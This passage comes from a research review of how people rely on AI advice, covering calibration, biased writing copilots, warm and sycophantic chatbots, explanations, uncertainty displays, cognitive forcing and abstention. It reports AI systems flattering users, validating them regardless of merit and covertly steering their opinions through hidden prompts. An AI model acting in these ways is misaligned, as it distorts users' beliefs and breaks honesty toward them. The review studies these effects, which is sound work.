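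Under Bayes' rule, if someone has no idea of the answer, their confidence in the advice should be about equal to how often they expect the adviser to be right. An average confidence of 76% would be right for a chatbot that answers about three in four such questions correctly. That is a plausible expectation, given how the newer models did on the same questions.

Calibration also has to be judged over a fair sample of questions. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a user always follows it and feels 80% sure of each answer. This user is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher tests the user on only the 20 questions the chatbot gets wrong, the user will still feel 80% sure but will get every answer wrong. In the film experiment, people without AI were well calibrated, with 30% confidence and 28% accuracy. People with AI had 76% confidence and 10% accuracy, but that gap can't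 be attributed to excessive trust alone, because the researchers' selection of questions contributed to it.

Shaw and Nave's puzzles are better evidence of miscalibration because people could check the answers. Anyone told that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the two prices and see that the total is wrong. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer before receiving any feedback. Average confidence was 82% with the chatbot and 78% without it. Confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong, but people's accuracy was 74% on the first kind and 38% on the second. Each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, but confidence gave people little help in deciding which of the chatbot's answers to check.

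Higher confidence can also be a mistake when a chatbot selects the evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule from sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot made them 5.4 points more confident over the session but less likely to find the rule, much like a chatbot instructed to supply only confirming examples. An example that fits someone's theory is good evidence if it might not have fit. Examples that a chatbot picks to match the theory will match it even if it is wrong, so they should not make the person more confident.

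People also need to know how good they are themselves. In an experiment reported in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), among equally able people, AI gave more help to those who judged their ability accurately. Those who knew that their ability was low gained the most. If users take notice of it, a display of the AI's uncertainty could help them judge whether the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

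### Trust and thinking in surveys

Surveys also link trust in AI to less careful thinking. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* describes a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which 319 knowledge workers, such as programmers and designers, gave 936 examples of using AI at work and assessed their own critical thinking. Workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. According to *Who Thinks First?* (2026), they also reported spending less effort on gathering information and solving problems, and more on verifying and integrating what the AI produced.

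The type of task could explain part of this connection. A worker who asks a chatbot to shorten a routine email has good reason both to trust it and to think little about the result. The same worker might trust it less and think harder when asking about a contract. Trust and critical thinking would then move in opposite directions even if neither affected the other. Deadlines also matter. One respondent used AI to save time and didn't have "much room to ponder over the result".

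Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities for *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026). Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand their coursework. The link with use was strongest for reflection, which was 0.66 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of use.

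The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, in which they drew arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects and software estimated the strength of each connection. The estimates don't show whether the arrows point the right way. Students who never liked puzzling over coursework may use AI more for that reason, and students who use AI a lot may come to trust it because it gets their work done. Choudhuri and colleagues often write of "effects", but acknowledge that their survey, which questioned each student once, shows associations, not causes.

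Both surveys also rely on people to judge their own thinking, which they can do badly. The programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Someone who reports thinking less may also have saved effort on a task that the AI handles well, and researchers would have to check the work to find out.

Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often, but they measured trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot or ignoring it could have changed how much people trusted it. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the chatbot's record. Their results with feedback are good evidence that giving people a reason to trust a chatbot makes them rely on it more, at least over five short conversations. Testing whether regular use weakens people's thinking habits would require randomly giving some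 workers or students AI for months, then comparing how they and those without it reason when neither group can use AI.

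## Opinion change from writing suggestions and from a chatbot's manner

Unlike puzzles and questions about film details, a question such as whether social media is good for society has no right answer, so researchers who study opinions usually measure whether people move towards the AI's view. People can move in their statements, beliefs or behaviour. A changed statement is a difference in what someone writes or says with the AI's help. A changed belief is a difference in what they think afterwards, which researchers usually measure with a survey. Changed behaviour is a difference in what they do, preferably when they have to give something up to do it. People may accept a suggested sentence they don't believe because it saves typing, or change their minds and never act on it.

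AI tools could influence opinions through the arguments they supply, as when a writing assistant keeps suggesting points for one side. They could also do so through the way they treat the user. A chatbot that is friendly, or agrees with whatever the user says, could influence opinions this way without promoting a position.

### Suggestions that take a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The rest had a writing assistant, running GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. A hidden prompt steered the suggestions in favour of social media for about half of these people and against it for the others.

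When the researchers instructed the copilot only once, at the start, its suggestions followed users who argued strongly for the other side. They therefore inserted a second instruction just before the user's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the copilot then suggested took the intended side. An assistant with a slight, accidental slant would probably have less effect than one steered this strongly.

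Other people judged the finished posts sentence by sentence. The control group argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Compared with the control group, people with the favourable copilot were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical copilot were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

To test whether beliefs had changed as well as the posts, the researchers later asked in a survey whether social media is good for society. Of those who had used the favourable copilot, 45% said it was, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical copilot moved answers by a similar amount in the other direction. The copilots shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations and the survey answers by about 0.2, so the posts made people look more persuaded than they were. Part of this gap may come from the measures, though,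 because one survey question is noisier than five sentences, and noise makes an effect look smaller.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and only 11.5% came entirely from the copilot. Most therefore did not simply leave the writing to the copilot, though some may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. The copilot shifted the posts of people who took less than 160 seconds about twice as much as the posts of people who took four to six minutes. Hurrying may have made people more willing to accept suggestions, or accepting suggestions may have made them faster.

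Few people noticed the slant in the copilot's suggestions. Of those who already held the view its suggestions supported, 10% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with that view. Only about a fifth of those who disagreed thought the copilot had affected their argument.

When AI changes what someone writes, the change can matter even if the writer's beliefs stay the same, because readers will take the statement as the writer's opinion. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from changes in the text itself. Some research measures only the text. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story and compared their answers with the AI's suggestions. Answers were more similar to the AI's text when people had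 seen a complete response rather than an outline. But people saw complete responses only for an analytical task and outlines only for a creative one, so the task may explain part of the difference. Similar wording also doesn't show that anyone came to agree with the AI.

### The same arguments as a list

The copilot might have changed people's minds simply by telling them things they hadn't thought of. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with a GPT-3.5 copilot biased towards standardised testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing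 alone.

People who used the copilot ended up nearly half a point closer to its view than the control group, on a five-point scale. The copilot had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't explain the whole shift. However, the list appeared once, before people started writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as people decided what to say next. Repetition and timing, as well as the experience of writing with the AI, could therefore explain the difference between the copilot and the list.

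About 30% of people with the copilot accepted none of its suggested words, yet their attitudes shifted too. People choose whether to accept suggestions, so this group may have differed from the control group from the start. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the position the copilot promoted accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing would have started further from that position, which would make their shift stronger evidence of the copilot's influence.

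The second experiment used GPT-4 and measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the copilot shifted towards the position its suggestions supported, while the control group's did not shift. Comparing opinions before and after writing gives better evidence of changed beliefs than a single survey at the end. The experiment shows only a short-term change, because the researchers did not test whether it lasted.

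Warning participants that the copilot was biased did not measurably reduce the shift in their opinions, whether they were told before they wrote or straight afterwards. The researchers had expected a warning to work because similar warnings have helped against misinformation. About three-quarters of the people with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But failing to notice the bias was probably not the main problem, since pointing it out made no measurable difference.

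Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may be unsure what they think and infer it from their own text. Or the copilot's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The last explanation fits especially well with the people who accepted no suggestions, since they still read them. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between the three, but under all of them a person could know about the bias and still be affected.

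Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. This is a form of cognitive forcing. Neither study tested it, but it might work better than a warning because the first arguments on the page would be the writer's own.

### A friendly tone

A chatbot may also influence people just by being warm. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot running GPT-4.1 answered three of the questions correctly and three wrongly. Each participant was randomly assigned a neutral or a warm version of the chatbot. The warm answers had the same content as the neutral ones but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants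 could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, people had about twice the odds of choosing its answer if it was warm. The published estimate implies an interval from 1.1 to 3.9 times. Yazan and colleagues call the influence of warmth indirect because it did not significantly change how often people were right or whether they checked. Every question had three wrong options, so warmth may have moved some people from another wrong answer to the chatbot's without changing how often they were right.

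The estimate for right answers, at 1.9 times the odds (p = .057), was almost the same as for the wrong answers, which Yazan and colleagues emphasise. Warmth may therefore have made people more inclined to agree in general, without making them worse at spotting errors. With right and wrong answers combined, the effect was not significant (p = .077), so the evidence is weak. Participants also saw only a mild contrast between the chatbots, rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

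Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more checked much less, but whether the answer was right made no detectable difference. The researchers had made right and wrong answers look similar, so people had few clues about which to check. Like Shaw and Nave, though, the researchers measured trust after the task, so the chatbot's mistakes could have lowered it.

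Opening ordinary web pages did not measurably improve accuracy either. For each question, the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it.

The experiment measured what people answered, which is not necessarily what they believed. Someone with no idea which country has the second-highest plant biodiversity may choose the chatbot's answer without being convinced by it.

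### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Chatbots are often friendly and agreeable at once, but *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately. In the study, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged that the person in the dispute was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply, written with GPT-4o, that either agreed with the forum or told them they had done nothing wrong, in either a friendly or a machine-like tone. The reply's verdict affected how they judged the dispute, but its tone did not.

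In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions made the model treat the person's actions as justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the agreeing chatbot than with the disagreeing one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
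| How right they felt they were | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the AI's response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of using it for similar questions | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The first row measures a belief and the second an intention. The researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them.

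In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the disagreeing chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it was not a neutral comparison. People who talked to it may have felt more in the wrong than before, which could account for some or all of the gap. We also cannot say that the people who felt more in the right were mistaken, because the researchers had asked for conflicts in which it was unclear who was to blame.

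Ordinary chatbots behave somewhat like the agreeing version. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 disputes in which the forum had blamed the writer, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version of the paper in *Science* under the same title. It covers three experiments with 2,405 people and also reports that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility.

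Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a more useful comparison in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four chatbot models. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, people whose chatbot was instructed to validate them became more extreme and more certain than either people whose chatbot had no special instructions or a control group. They also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A disagreeable chatbot did not make people less extreme, so criticism in the comparison group can't be the only cause of the effect here.

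People who talked to the disagreeable chatbot enjoyed it less and were less keen to use it again. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, Rathje and colleagues concluded that enjoyment came from validation. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers who train models on users' ratings could unintentionally make them more sycophantic. Students also rated the mathematics tutors more highly than their exam results justified.

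Sycophancy is hard to recognise during a conversation. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people mentioned objectivity about equally often when describing the agreeing and the disagreeing chatbot. According to Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, sycophantic replies affect people even when they recognise the sycophancy (Fortune, 2026).

A user would learn more by also asking a chatbot the opposite question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* gives the example of asking whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?" A chatbot is likely to agree, but it is also likely to agree if the user asks whether films are getting shorter, so its agreement is no more informative than that of a medical model that repeats the doctor's diagnosis.

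### Advice about a donation

Changes in beliefs and intentions matter less if they don't change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour with real money. The analysis included 572 people, about a quarter of whom acted only as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice.

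Participants rated the AI about 0.9 to 1 standard deviations more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The human advisers were not experts and wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. The AI also shared more facts about the charity and gave more reasons for its recommendations. Participants may therefore have preferred the adviser that was better informed and said more, regardless of whether it was human.

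The AI affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Maier and colleagues consider this a fairer comparison than earlier ones with replies from Reddit, where people expect an argument. Even so, the average planned donation did not differ significantly between any of the groups. It was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

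AI advice may still have had an effect. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that people given AI advice donated between £10 less, a third of the average donation, and £1 more than people given no advice. The researchers' own Bayesian analysis gives only weak support for no difference between these two groups.

A sycophantic adviser might also leave the average unchanged. Suppose one person plans to give £10 and another £50. If the adviser tells both that their plan is sensible, they will still give £30 on average, although both may feel surer of their choice. People who received advice had stated a preference beforehand, and that preference strongly predicted their final decision. The result is therefore good evidence against a large average effect on behaviour, but it doesn't contradict the finding that agreement makes people more certain.

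When asked directly, with no user to influence it, the model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it was accommodating the user's perspective. GPT-3 had also followed its users until Jakesch and colleagues added the second hidden instruction. A model's opinions in a test without users may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it gives in conversation, unless someone has instructed it to keep pushing one side.

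### Five days of relationship advice

One conversation may be too short to change much. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, an AI company, tested whether personalisation made a chatbot more influential. They followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long survey they had completed before the study, and the control group's kept no information between sessions.

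Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. Personalisation didn't significantly affect any of these changes. Akbulut and colleagues attribute them to repeated exposure. However, every group used a chatbot and the topic changed each day, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of using the chatbot from that of the topics or of answering the same survey questions five times.

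On the first day, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice than the control group, by 0.34 points with the memory version and 0.39 with the survey version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much can feel intrusive. But the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day and differed from the control version only in its instructions to personalise replies, so those instructions may have caused the difference in that group. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, fastest in the survey group.

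After the last session, the researchers tested overreliance with a task separate from the conversations. Participants looked for unusual uses for a household object and could accept the AI's suggestions, some of which were impossible. The groups with personalised chatbots did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, the memory group did accept more of the plausible ones than the control group.

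Advice from AI may also affect whom people want to ask next. Akbulut and colleagues report that by the end of their study, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports a similar concern from five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. These findings mostly concern how people felt about asking for help, and someone who finds talking to friends more effortful may still call them as often as before.

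Akbulut and colleagues measured one behaviour directly by counting how often people revealed something personal in their messages. The count rose over the five days in every group, and faster in the memory group. But people in the memory group did not report disclosing more than the others did.

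## Explanations, probabilities, abstention and forced pauses

A friendly tone or a memory of past conversations doesn't help users judge whether an answer is right. Designers who want users to check answers have tried showing the AI's reasons or uncertainty, having it withhold some advice, and making users stop and think.

### An answer in four formats

Cohen and colleagues, who ran the law school test experiment, also compared formats on RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. One hundred students each tried ten hard puzzles. Twenty worked without AI, and the other 80 were split evenly among four AI displays. One display showed only the AI's answer. The other three added a written explanation, a heatmap of the image areas that most affected the answer, or the AI's probability for each option.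 The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six of the ten.

Students without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between formats. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the answer itself.

The formats may still have affected how students used the answer. With written explanations, the agreement rate was 84.2% and the recovery rate 16.2%, compared with 75.8% and 37.5% with probabilities. But the groups were small, with only 80 decisions behind each recovery rate, and the differences between formats were not significant for recovery (p = .055) or agreement (p = .21). If these rates were accurate, explanations would give better results than probabilities only when the AI was right more than about 72% of the time.

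The model also differed between formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers with written explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, produced those with heatmaps or probabilities. The researchers selected the puzzles separately for each group. Claude's wrong answers may simply have been harder to spot than DCNet's.

A smaller study avoided this problem by adding the explanation in a separate step. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing a written explanation or heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed with the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanation seems to have made students slightly more confident without making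 them more accurate, although the extra time with the puzzle could have had the same effect.

Explanations did much better on the law school questions, which 80 students answered, each using one of four displays. ChatGPT-5 produced the answers for every group and again got six of ten right.

| Display | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
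| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students given ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, where readers have to translate words into shapes. The researchers also prompted the models differently, asking Claude to justify the best answer to each puzzle and ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options. Comments on every option help a reader compare them, while a justification of one answer mainly gives reasons to accept it.

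### Explanations that people can check

According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Suppose an AI tells someone that 221 is not a prime number. Working this out without help means trying several divisors, but the explanation "221 = 13 × 17" takes one multiplication to check. If the AI wrongly called 221 prime and explained that no smaller number except 1 divides it, checking would take as long as solving the problem, so the explanation could persuade the person but not help them check the answer.

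Microsoft's 2024 review of about 50 papers likewise recommends explanations designed to help users verify answers. Other explanations can make a model look better than it is. *Who Does What* cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

Radiologists might benefit from explanations because they can compare them with the scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists in the United States diagnosed 20 cases each. A control group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

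Radiologists were most accurate when they saw step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group's (interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than that of those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists followed the AI only partly support this.

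| GPT-4's output | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also right. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with the plain diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have made right answers more convincing without making wrong ones easier to spot. The researchers suggest that the list may have done harm because five named options can make it seem that nothing is missing.

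The format also changed GPT-4's accuracy, which was 80% with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage of the reasoning disappeared. Radiologists shown the reasoning were right 94% of the time, and those shown the list 96%. This check excludes the cases in which the format changed whether GPT-4 was right, and radiologists shown the reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. But some of the 12-point gain probably came from more accurate advice.

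### Displaying uncertainty

People could use an AI's probabilities to decide which answers to check. To test how useful their puzzle probabilities were, Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of the students who had seen them. The rule used the AI's answer if its probability was more than 10 percentage points above that of the next option, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The students saw the same probabilities, so they could have done better by using them more consistently.

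This works only if the probabilities are lower for wrong answers. On the law school questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each option, and it often gave very high figures for wrong answers. Students who saw these figures did no better than those who saw only the answer.

The effect of showing uncertainty also depends on where it appears. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on small pieces of text, on the relations in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on small pieces of text made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. The other two formats lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. People who saw marks on relations also opened fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because they felt that the answer had already been checked.

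### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time.

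Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three were forcing designs, in which people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds while the AI seemed to process the image. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

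| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions. When the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so by a rough calculation from these averages, this small loss cancelled most of the gain on questions where the AI was wrong. Even with forcing, people misled by a wrong suggestion did much worse than people without AI.

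Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off because people handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. However, people who notice wrong suggestions have good reason to trust a system less, so the extra effort may not explain all of the dislike.

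Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two halves by "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoy it more. In the other half, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. But both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the evidence for unequal benefits is limited.

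Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. The veterinary radiologists who made a provisional decision before seeing the AI's estimates rarely changed their answers, even when the AI was right.

Cognitive forcing has also had unclear results when people review the plans that AI systems write before starting a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered quiz questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if its most important step changed, a third did both and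 a fourth did neither. The quiz group overrelied on the AI least, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the group that did neither exercise.

A statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks gave the opposite ranking: people who took the assumptions quiz were significantly less accurate than people with no forcing. The model also reversed which tasks were hard. Both reversals may have occurred because the model was predicting wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case its results would support the quiz. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the quiz.

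### Friction in every turn

In Chen and Gero (2026), *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, 24 people wrote short answers to essay questions with six unusual versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. They also used an ordinary version and wrote one answer alone. The table shows how each kind of friction compared with the ordinary chatbot. Ownership is how strongly people felt the writing was theirs, on a five-point scale.

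| Friction | Ownership | Remembered more of their text | Recognised their own sentence more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies only with questions | +2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt needs 20 words; reply is about half as long as the prompt | +1.92 | Yes | No |
| Reply is one sentence long | +1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Reply is visible for 15 seconds at a time | +1.21 | Yes | No |
| User drafts an answer before the reply | +1.04 | No | No |
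| Reply is visible only while user holds down four keys | +1.00 | Yes | No |

"Yes" means a statistically significant improvement. All six versions increased workload and the time people took. People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the version that required long prompts.

Drafting an answer first did not significantly improve memory, although it is the friction most like Buçinca and colleagues' design, in which people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Chen and Gero suggest that the chatbot could still give people finished text to copy after they had written a draft. In the two versions that improved both kinds of memory, people had to put the answer together themselves.

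Writing without a chatbot gave people the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot), and took less time on average than any of the six chatbot versions. People who mainly want to remember and own what they write may therefore be better off without a chatbot than with one made deliberately awkward to use. The experiment didn't test whether friction helps people notice errors, because the essay questions had no right answers.

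One participant got around the friction by typing strings of repeated letters to meet the minimum prompt length, and another by pasting in the chatbot's earlier replies. A participant who already had an argument and wanted evidence for it found the questions frustrating, much like the users who expected an answer from the search copilot that coached them. Whether friction is useful depends partly on how far someone has got with the task.

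### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can also avoid giving wrong advice by giving none. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how abstaining affects people's response to the advice they do get. The analysis included 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they were right.

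The AI advised the control group on all eight decisions. It advised the other group on six and displayed "No advice available" on the other two, which were picked at random from the third to the sixth. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them, so its advice was never wrong. The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

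| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between participants who rated themselves highly and everyone else (p = .016), though the decrease among everyone else could be due to chance. Only about a quarter of participants rated themselves highly, so the two changes roughly cancel out across the whole sample.

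Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. Before the first abstention, experts whose first choice was wrong accepted the advice at similar rates in both groups (61% and 57%). Afterwards, the rate was 67% with the AI that sometimes abstained and 41% with the AI that always advised. Experts with the abstaining AI also reported less mental burden. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that evaluating advice is tiring and that occasional breaks keep people receptive. But they estimate that the lower burden raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, far less than the 15-point difference.

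The instructions may also have contributed. They told people that the abstaining AI would give advice when this was likely to help, although it actually abstained at random. This could have made the remaining advice seem more valuable. The researchers found no sign that it raised experts' confidence in the AI, and acceptance was similar before the first abstention, which suggests that the instructions alone did not cause the difference.

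Accepting more advice was harmless in this experiment because the AI was always right, so the results can't show whether abstention would also make people accept more wrong advice. A real system would probably abstain when it was unsure, which helps only if users do better on those questions alone than with its advice. Suppose the AI would be right on half of them, and users have an agreement rate of 90% and a recovery rate of 30%. With advice, they would get 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% right. If they would get only 50% right alone, they would do better with the advice, even though half of it is wrong.

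### After people see errors

Abstention hides errors, but users of most systems eventually see some. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks affect reliance differently from errors on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A random price determined whether they got to use it, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

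The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because people are surprised when an AI fails at something easy. Someone who had seen the AI fail on simple diagrams might sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones, but an average can hide this.

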